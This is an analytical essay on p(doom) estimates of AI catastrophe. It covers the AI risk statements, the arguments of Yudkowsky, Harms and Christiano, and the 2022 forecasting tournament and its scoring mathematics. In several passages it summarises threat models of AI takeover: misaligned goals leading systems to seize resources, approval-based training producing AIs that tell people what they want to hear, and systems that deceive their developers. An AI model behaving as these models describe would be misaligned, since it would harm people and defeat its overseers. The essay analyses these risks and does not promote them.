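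In the same interview Bengio said that a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, 200 times lower than his 20% estimate, would have been enough to make him devote the rest of his life to preventing it. He has since relied more on this reasoning than on the 20% figure. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his view that even a small chance of catastrophe is unacceptable when the worst case is extinction. This shifts his emphasis but does not contradict his earlier estimate.

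Bengio also makes the burden-of-proof argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He writes that many people who tell him not to worry have intuitions but "no convincing chain of reasoning", and he thinks that, given such uncertainty, rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle. In a comment on Chappell's essay, fergusq argues the opposite, that the burden lies with whoever makes an extraordinary claim.

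That would be a good reply to someone who said that catastrophe will happen. But "the risk is one in ten million" is also a very confident claim. In support, Grilo reports knowing of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggests otherwise, which is uncomfortably close to the doctors' "no evidence". An advocate who has shown that catastrophe is credible can fairly ask for reasons from someone who thinks the danger is nil. But someone who accepts a risk of 0.5% and opposes a ban on superintelligence already agrees that catastrophe is credible, so the advocate needs a further argument for the ban.

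### Twenty-two words in May 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that ranks reducing the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories endorsed no probability, date, explanation of how AI would kill everyone, or view of what governments should do about it.

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, initiated the statement. He testified to Canada's parliament that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly told the *New York Times* that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Hendrycks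 wanted it short so that experts who disagreed about the particular risks or remedies could still sign together, and said that a long menu of interventions "dilutes the message".

The Center wrote in its introduction that the statement aimed to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the worst risks seriously. Common knowledge requires people to know that others share their view, as well as holding it themselves. Signatures establish this without a percentage. Hendrycks's explanation concerns risks and remedies, but it also applies to probabilities. Amodei, whose estimates range from 10% to 25%, signed the statement, as did Hassabis, who could hardly have signed one that included "10%".

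The word "priority" implies that the risk is not vanishingly small, but little more. Counting only deaths, extinction is about a thousand times as bad as a pandemic that kills eight million people, so a signatory could give the two equal priority while thinking extinction a thousandth as likely. The comparison also leaves open how much effort is enough. A commenter on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post announcing the statement on a forum for effective altruists, pointed out that the world neglects pandemics and nuclear war, so treating AI risk the same way would not be very reassuring.

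The breadth of the coalition had a drawback. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and was then surprised by the headlines. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he doesn't think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He conceded that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction". It is hard to blame the drafters for his misreading, but his case shows that a list of names is weak evidence of what each person on it believes.

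The organisers also described the statement in stronger terms than its text. In the headline of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the Center for AI Safety said that experts warned of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War". A reader of the headline would think the signatories had compared the sizes of the risks, when they had compared only their priority.

### A prohibition in October 2025

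The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* also gives no probability of catastrophe, but it does propose a policy. Its more than 71,000 signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Extinction appears only in the introduction, at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people becoming economically obsolete, so someone who dismisses the risk of extinction but fears mass unemployment could sign in good conscience.

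The organisers again wanted to create common knowledge, this time of opposition to a rush to superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz places the new statement between the 2023 statement and an open letter of March 2023, which demanded an immediate pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He considers it more prescriptive than naming a priority, though it doesn't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

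Dean Ball called the statement counterproductive. He argued that a real prohibition would need a global body to enforce it, and that the signatories might dislike that body once someone described it. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to implement. Tegmark is right that a demand can come before the details, but Ball's objection has more force here than it would have had against the 2023 text, because a policy can have drawbacks that merely naming a priority does not.

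The drawbacks of a prohibition make the likelihood of catastrophe relevant again. The signatories place the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy scientists and the public before going ahead. Few people would accept that for every technology that might conceivably go wrong, so defenders of the prohibition have to explain why superintelligence is different. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, appealed to the odds. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him describing superintelligence as a technology that has, by its developers' own account, "a significant chance to cause human extinction".

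### What makes a possibility credible

Some advocates think it is useless to claim only that catastrophe is possible. In the discussion under Isaac King's essay against p(doom), one of them calls "bad things are theoretically possible, therefore we should worry" a bad argument that nobody should use, but considers "bad things are likely" fine. Another commenter recalls that many people used to dismiss appeals to tiny probabilities of enormous harm as mathematical blackmail, a complaint people also make about Pascal's wager. That commenter says the big change came when advocates stressed that the probability was not tiny.

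They are right about bare possibility. Alexander's starship differs from every other imaginable starship in that astronomers have seen it. The nearest equivalent for AI is that large companies say they are trying to build superintelligence and investors are funding it. Mathers thinks this deserves some weight even though the companies have reasons to exaggerate, and adds that advanced AI, unlike extrasensory perception, would break no known law of physics.

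To show that a danger is credible, advocates also need to explain how it could happen, in steps that people can examine. Krueger gave the Canadian parliament such an explanation without any percentages. In his account, companies are trying to build systems much smarter than people, but they grow these systems by training and do not understand how they work. They can instil goals only approximately, and even a small error might lead a superintelligent system to take the resources people need to survive. A critic can dispute a particular step, for instance by showing that researchers have learned to read a system's goals. But a plausible story can include several unlikely steps, so the account shows how a catastrophe could happen but is weaker evidence of how likely one is.

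The concern of people who know the field is also evidence that catastrophe is credible, though advocates rely on it too heavily. Yarrow Bouchard, also commenting under Chappell's essay, points out that plenty of clever people believe in alien visitors, and that far more professors believe in Hinduism than in the imminent arrival of human-level AI. Nobody concludes from this that each belief deserves at least a 1% chance. Bouchard would defer to climate scientists, who form an expert community with reliable methods, but doubts that forecasters of advanced AI form one. Hinton and Bengio are clearly experts on neural networks, but their expertise bears more directly on what AI systems may soon be able to do than on whether humanity would survive them.

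An essay in the magazine Noema proposes a more demanding test. It grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence arrives. The essay argues that any path from there to extinction would still pass a number of "checkpoints", red flags that would help people recognise when a hypothetical danger was becoming real. Sceptics and advocates could watch for these together, but the test depends on people seeing them in time. Krueger told the parliamentarians that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If that's correct, the absence of red flags would be only weak evidence of safety, even though a red flag would be strong evidence of danger.

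## The case for dropping both and arguing about causes and policies

Some of the people most alarmed about AI dislike p(doom) and think "AI could kill us" is too weak. They would rather argue about what would cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it. One of them is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking summed up his argument, Soares asked for less emphasis on "might kill us". He said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Critics can examine that causal claim even though it includes no percentage.

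### Yudkowsky's objections to the number

Yudkowsky gave five objections to p(doom) in a thread on X, which *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. One is that a single figure ignores what people will do about the risk. He wants "action-conditional doom", the probability of catastrophe given a particular response. Paul Christiano's estimates from April 2023 show how much the response can matter. In *I’m often asked* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, assuming people made realistic efforts to avoid one. In the comments he guessed 80% to 90% if people never made any effort. Someone who hears only "22%" can't tell whether Christiano thinks the problem is mild or expects people to work hard on it. Christiano also doubted that "no effort" is a coherent scenario, so anyone who asks for a conditional estimate needs to specify the condition.

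Yudkowsky also objects that people with the same number "may have wildly different models" of the danger. A commenter under Christiano's post put the chance of takeover at 24%, almost the same as Christiano's estimate, but thought the world could withstand other AI-related disasters much better than Christiano did. The commenter also assigned a third of the probability to outcomes outside the usual categories, and suspected the two takeover estimates matched mainly because such numbers carry so little information. Another commenter, under Yudkowsky's thread, imagines two people at a party who each announce the average of a private list of numbers. If both say "seven", they will probably think they agree, even if their lists have nothing in common.

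In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King lists the many events and periods the term can refer to and points out that each meaning comes with its own disagreements. Two people may differ over whether language models can ever match human intelligence, whether such a system would quickly become superintelligent, or whether a superintelligence would be hard to align. Evidence about one of these questions may have no bearing on the others. A commenter on the essay gives a hypothetical example of how the confusion can also hide agreement. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that people lose power to AI. Bob thinks that outcome is 95% likely, but he takes "doom" to mean extinction and answers 5%, so Alice concludes that he is an optimist.

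One of Yudkowsky's objections is that forcing an intuition into a number may "do violence to your own mind", and he avoids doing it himself. One commenter complains of never having seen a longer defence of this claim, especially one that weighs the harm against the benefits of clear and consistent estimates. The commenter with the party example partly defends it, and argues that a number summarises someone's thinking but leaves out how they reached it, and that a number anywhere in a LessWrong post tends to take up about half of the discussion below. These are good reasons to keep numbers out of some posts, but they are little evidence that forming an estimate in private damages anyone's thinking.

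He adds that most people lack even basic training in calibration, so they cannot give a meaningful figure when somebody demands one. Neel Nanda declined to answer partly because he lacked confidence, which training might help with. His other reason was that the custom of asking gives these figures too much importance, and neither training nor giving a range would address that.

Yudkowsky thinks people use the number as "some sort of weird astrological sign", a badge of identity that makes it harder to think about the underlying questions without pressure. King agrees, and says that people worried about AI celebrate when somebody powerful uses the term "p(doom)", while their opponents reply with "doomer". *In partial defence of p(doom)* concedes that the term may make people reluctant to hold or share unusual beliefs, and does not aim to spread it further, but defends it as a slightly faster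 way to find out where people disagree.

King's remedy is plain language for general audiences, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology." Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026 similarly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Axios reports. One reply to King is that opponents will say every technology is risky and people are still here, which is hard to answer without talking about probabilities. Another is that believing AI may well kill everyone marks people out far more than using the term p(doom). This seems right, and it limits what advocates can gain by dropping the term, since they would still hold the belief that their opponents mock.

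### One forecaster, several kinds of doom

Christiano's 2023 post is the clearest example of the ambiguity, because he answered several versions of the question at once. In his estimates, "powerful AI" means AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
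| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

The last figure is the sum of three others. Christiano added the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction without a takeover, for instance through a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent failures, such as a lasting dystopia:

P(spoiled future) = 0.22 + 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.46

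The table also implies about an even chance that most people would survive an AI takeover (0.11 / 0.22 = 0.5). Depending on what the questioner meant by doom, Christiano could have answered 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% without changing his mind. He also asked readers to treat the figures as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer the same question with 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

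Christiano wrote the post because people had misread numbers he gave on a podcast. He had said there was maybe "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, which Fortune (2023) and The Independent both reported. A tweet then presented his 50% as the probability of AI killing everyone. Christiano replied that this was not really right, since he had meant the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future. The closest estimate in his list to the tweet's claim is an 11% chance of most people dying in a takeover. The confusion also made him sound more optimistic than he was. One commenter, who put the chance of a spoiled future at 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%.

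These estimates are more than three years old, but his newer ones have had similar problems. In September 2026, Christiano made his case in words in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* and gave numbers only in a footnote. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, and explained that the figures only convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

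Two months later he lectured in Toronto and defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" and people are as powerless to stop them as one person trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers go as fast as they can. He hoped governments would slow them down. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) opens by giving the odds as a coin toss "over the next year or so". This shortens the period by about two thirds, and the condition appears only in a quotation further down.

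Leaving out the percentage doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano told the same audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The subheading on Wells's article makes a different claim, that AI "will probably kill most of us". No single ordinary cause accounts for most deaths, so AI could be the most likely cause at a probability well below 50%.

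In an interview the week after the lectures, which Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a rough estimate of 10% for a takeover within a year. That is more than double the 4% in his September footnote, for what sounds like much the same event. He may have changed his mind, or his estimate may have drifted, since he said in 2023 that his estimates vary from day to day.

### Asking for a policy

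Yudkowsky suggests that people who want to learn how others think should instead ask them for "the minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction, and he counts "nothing" as an acceptable answer.

One commenter answered that if human-level AI would take far more computing power than today's largest systems use, the minimum policy is a permanent global halt, enforced by China and the United States under a treaty. In the commenter's view, if anyone could build it with a training run costing less than $50 million, there may be no policy that works. This answer shows that the commenter thinks robust alignment is impossible and that whether a ban could succeed depends on the cost of building AI, which a listener could not learn from "My p(doom) is 90%."

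Christiano's interview provides another example. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, a rival country could steal its work and race ahead. Constantin reports that Christiano thought fixing the security could take six to 12 months. Nobody could infer this argument from his 10% estimate, and a critic can dispute each step of it.

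The main objection is that the question treats prevention as all or nothing. Some risk remains under any policy, so one commenter asks whether Yudkowsky wants a policy that leaves a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of extinction. Another finds this "unhelpfully intellectual", arguing that when someone asks how to fix a door, we tell them to replace the broken hinge, and nobody insists on stating the probability that a new hinge will work. A third replies that fixing doors is vastly easier than predicting the future. This commenter argues that in 1920 there was no such simple answer to what minimum policy would prevent Germany from invading France in the next 50 years, and that it would have been better to ask which policies best supported peace.

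Yudkowsky's defenders have tried to define "prevent". One suggests a policy good enough that extinction from AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority. Another suggests bringing the risk down to about the background risk of nuclear war. A commenter recalls Yudkowsky saying that he would take any solution that left at most a 50% chance of doom, but couldn't find the source. On Christiano's 2023 estimates, the efforts he already expected would meet the 50% standard, since even his broadest figure was 46%, but they would almost certainly fail the one based on nuclear war. So two people who want to compare their minimum policies first have to agree on a tolerable probability, even though the question was meant to avoid probabilities.

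Some other objections look easier to fix. One critic asks whose policy it should be and why a single policy has to be enough. Somebody replies that a set of policies can count as one, and a speaker can say whether they mean a treaty or a rule for one company. The critic also objects that a preferred policy, like a p(doom), depends on someone's picture of how AI will develop and reveals that picture only indirectly, but grants that the question might help to build coalitions. Another commenter describes two people who argued fruitlessly about the value of free speech, then quickly agreed once they discussed particular rules for social media. That is encouraging for anyone who wants a policy adopted. But Yudkowsky proposed the question to learn how other people think things work, and people who agree on a policy for different reasons may never find out why they agreed.

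### "If anyone builds it, everyone dies"

The second substitute is a conditional claim, which Yudkowsky and Soares made the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence built with anything like present methods. The title describes what happens if someone builds it, without forecasting whether anyone will. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, separates this claim from two others in the book: that humanity may plausibly build superintelligence with such methods, and that people should take dramatic action to stop until they have better ones. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the remedy as a binding freeze on most advanced AI research.

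*The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the subject, has the same form. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that if researchers build superintelligence with roughly today's understanding, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals and very likely to have the wrong ones, and that this would be lethal. They finish by arguing that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. For percentages, they quote Hinton, who gave 10% within 20 years on one occasion and more than 50% on another.

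Harms gives two reasons for arguing this way. He thinks people should discuss ideas, using probability as a tool, and not dwell on whether somebody has the right final probability. This is a big part of why he detests the p(doom) "meme". He also thinks a single number obscures the choice people still have, because somebody who expects a global ban may report a low p(doom) and sound relaxed about building superintelligence. Harms calls "We might stop, therefore my P(doom) is low" a bad take. He describes the book's view as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope".

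### A reviewer at 2.6%

Harms wrote this in reply to a review of the book by a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The blogger divides the route to catastrophe into five steps. He thinks it 90% likely that people build AI capable of seizing power, and 30% likely that ordinary training then fails to make it safe. He gives 30% to better alignment methods failing as well, 40% to nobody catching the danger and shutting the systems down in time, and 80% to AI being able to defeat humanity:

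P(catastrophe) = 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Bentham's Bulldog calls himself a "rosy optimist" compared with others who have looked into the subject, but still considers a 2.6% risk insanely high. He thinks his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car crash, and he wants the world to do far more about it. But he worries that the book's near-certainty will lead people to the wrong strategy, "just try to ban it, everything else is futile", whereas he considers alignment research hugely important.

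Harms denies that MIRI thinks everything else is futile, and points out that he does alignment research there himself. He also thinks the charge of overconfidence misreads the book. The book argues that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with modern methods, but it does not tell readers to be more than 90% sure of this. Its authors became this pessimistic after years of looking for solutions and finding none. Harms thinks a non-expert who becomes equally pessimistic after reading one short book is probably making a mistake.

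The distinction is logically sound, but a title without "probably" encourages that mistake. In *The Problem*, MIRI makes the same case in milder words without weakening its argument. *The Problem* refers to an "expected outcome" and to technology that is "likely to cause human extinction".

Harms's stronger reply is that the calculation commits what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into enough steps and give each a moderate probability can make almost anything look unlikely, and they tend to forget other routes to the same outcome. Harms shows that the same method can just as easily make catastrophe look likely. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and someone gives each year a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of survival, the chance that AI kills everyone comes out at 63%. Bentham's Bulldog addresses the fallacy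 by saying that each of his probabilities assumes the earlier safeguards have failed. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply.

Even if he multiplied correctly, the result is fragile. Suppose he had been 20 percentage points less hopeful about each of three safeguards, which are ordinary training, better alignment methods and a timely shutdown:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

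His estimate would be four times as high. It also leaves out misuse. Harms notes that the review gives a separate 8% to catastrophes that people cause using AI, so Bentham's Bulldog would already be near 10% on a broader definition of doom.

His numbers are useful for something else, though. The book's claim assumes that people build superintelligence, that they use present methods, and, on the most natural reading, that nobody shuts it down in time. Keeping only the steps that remain gives his answer to the question that the book asks:

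P(catastrophe, given those conditions) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

So Bentham's Bulldog puts the probability at about 24%, while Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain. The disagreement is large, but much smaller than it looks from the 2.6% figure, and most of it comes from one step. Bentham's Bulldog thinks ordinary training will probably produce AI that poses no existential threat, since rewarding current systems for good behaviour has made them friendly. Harms thinks no existing system is aligned, and that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. He argues that training on human approval teaches an AI what people want to hear, so slaveholders who trained one this way would get an AI that argued for slavery. Harms wanted an argument about causes like this one, but finding it took a list of probabilities.

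Advocates who claim near-certainty may also lose allies. In a discussion about MIRI's public messages, one LessWrong commenter said that putting the chance of "doom" above 99.9% "sounds crazy" and could make the whole case less credible. The commenter thought it more persuasive to say that experts disagree so widely that nobody can be sure AI is safe. A defender of MIRI replied that people who are sure would be dishonest to say "we're really not sure." The commenter answered that it would be honest if "we" meant humanity. Both have a point, and advocates can compromise by reporting their own view and the disagreement together. *The Problem* comes close to this when it quotes Hinton's lower figure alongside its own bleaker conclusion.

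Yudkowsky suspects that people often choose milder wording because it is what they can say in polite company. A staff member at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who has believed since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would "probably" kill or severely disempower everyone, gives a different reason for his "probably": the limits on how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood future technology. Lawfare notes that much has changed in AI since 2022 while Yudkowsky's pessimism has stayed the same. That could mean that the evidence has kept supporting his view, or that little of it could have changed his mind.

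The advocates can't ignore the question of confidence entirely, because their remedy depends on it. A reader who puts the risk at 3% and finds that intolerable has reason to support far more safety research. Whether that reader should also support a freeze on most advanced AI research depends on how much of the 3% the freeze would remove and what people would lose because of it.

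## Whether the probabilities are falsely precise

A 3% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is little help in deciding whether to support a freeze on AI research if the right figure could as easily be 0.03% or 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor think every published estimate is this uncertain. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they call forecasts of extinction from AI "far too unreliable to be useful for policy".

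Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to one-off probabilities, and largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of them. They also don't mind academics or companies forecasting extinction. Their concern is with governments, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom on the basis of a probability should explain to the public where it came from. If the two of them announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, they argue, nobody would act on it before asking for the evidence. A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory, or personal judgement backed by a good record, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all of these fail for AI.

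### Past cases and theories

An insurer who prices car insurance must choose a reference class, such as all drivers in the same city. Different choices might change the estimated risk by about 20%, a difference small enough for an insurer to accept. The choice is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock's example is a Greek exit from the euro. No country had ever left the currency, but a forecaster could still treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency.

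People have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. Alexander's two sets of precedents support their objection, since one suggested a risk near 0% and the other a risk near 100%.

A good theory can support a probability when there are no past cases to count. Sherlock Holmes once put the chance of catching a burglar at exactly two thirds, because he had worked out that the man was searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are the one existential risk for which a similar approach works. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact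 would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power a human-level system needs, based on comparisons with the brain. Those estimates rest on much shakier assumptions, and they don't address whether anyone could control the system.

Even plenty of data would not necessarily help. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, uses data on over 13,000 terrorist attacks from a 50-year period, whose death tolls follow a neat statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the curve would have to hold for another seven. If it bent downwards very slightly, the probability could be a thousand times lower.

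Narayanan and Kapoor are right on both counts, and Molly Hickman accepts in her reply to them that AI has no agreed reference class. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, which can respond to evidence, such as whether present systems deceive their developers, but no formula turns that evidence into a percentage.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect careful judgements is a tournament run from June to October 2022 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found. It recruited 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. They typically spent dozens of hours on it, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence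 of Technological Risk* (2023), and could win prizes for writing good explanations.

The organisers knew the format was a poor fit for the subject. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters get feedback on such questions very slowly. For questions about events after 2030, the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers.

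Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| More than 10% of people die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
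| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and Narayanan and Kapoor couldn't distinguish the lowest quarter's answers from zero on the published graph. The spread was even wider for extinction within the next few years, for which titotal notes that AI experts gave answers from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

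Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) presented as a main finding. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the persistent gap would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They point out in support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everybody else was. Some participants explain the gap differently, saying they had run out of energy by the time the two groups met.

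A smaller project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find the questions, answerable by 2030, that would most change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the project's finding that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

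Much of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the AI experts seems to have been about when powerful AI would arrive and how long a catastrophe would then take. After the tournament, organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% and 7%, so the experts' figure went from about nine times the superforecasters' to little more than twice. Only 23 AI experts answered, and the definitions of extinction differed slightly. Still, it would be odd for the gap to shrink this way if the numbers measured only how much each group worries about AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

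### Forecasters F and G

When people can't agree on the evidence, they could trust whoever has the better forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor first object that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to another. If an excellent election forecaster announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it. Forecasters with good records also disagree. Samotsvety, the forecasting team whose record Alexander admires, put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. Takeover is a broader event than extinction, but that hardly explains the gap between this estimate and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

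Narayanan and Kapoor's second objection is that nobody can tell from a forecaster's record whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always knows the true probability of an event and states it. G also knows it but never goes below 1%, so G states a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G. The answer is about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

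These huge numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, F's average advantage per forecast under the logarithmic score is only on the order of ε², because the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. But each forecaster's score varies a great deal depending on which events they face and how those events turn out. The number of forecasts needed to average out this variation grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

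Tournaments usually put the same questions to everybody, and then most of the luck cancels. Whenever the true probability is above 1%, F and G give the same forecast and get the same score. Only the remaining questions matter. Under the logarithmic score, the average difference between them is about ε²/4 per question, and the variance of that difference is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations:

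N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

For the Brier score, the formula gives about 8.1/ε², or 81,000 questions. So the requirement falls from a hundred million or a trillion to roughly 100,000. It falls much further if the organisers ask only about unlikely events. If every question has a true probability below 1%, the formula for the logarithmic score gives 10.8/ε, or about 1,080 questions. That is enough because the true probabilities average 0.5%, so about five of the 1,080 events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply about eleven.

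Gross exaggeration is even easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore expose the kind of forecaster Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, who is wrong about rare events by several orders of magnitude.

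This supports the idea that people can test forecasters on small probabilities, but it doesn't validate anybody's p(doom). The whole tournament had 172 questions, and few subjects offer hundreds of unlikely, independent events. Finer distinctions require many more questions, and showing in the same way that 0.01% is too high would take about 30,000. Above all, a forecaster who did well on bank failures and volcanic eruptions would have shown good habits with small numbers, not knowledge of superintelligence. Nor does this answer the objection about aliens, and Narayanan and Kapoor could have made their case without the mathematics.

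### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
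| Result on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Result on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusts these estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because research finds that trained forecasters do better than specialists. This evidence gives little reason for that preference, since the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions and the superforecasters did worse on AI. Their estimates of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive by 2070, so their 0.38% probably depended on their expecting slower progress than has occurred. They might well give a higher figure now.

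That doesn't vindicate the pessimists, because participants who were more accurate in the short run were no more and no less worried about existential risk than the others. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasters can be too optimistic about technology as well as too sceptical. Both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were further off.

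The reciprocal scores are weak evidence in the other direction, because the people who best predicted other participants' answers were less worried than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts had 0.24%. But that group of experts contained only five people, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored well mainly by predicting one another. They are a small social circle who discuss forecasts a lot, so their scores may show only that they know one another's views.

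### Surveys and panels

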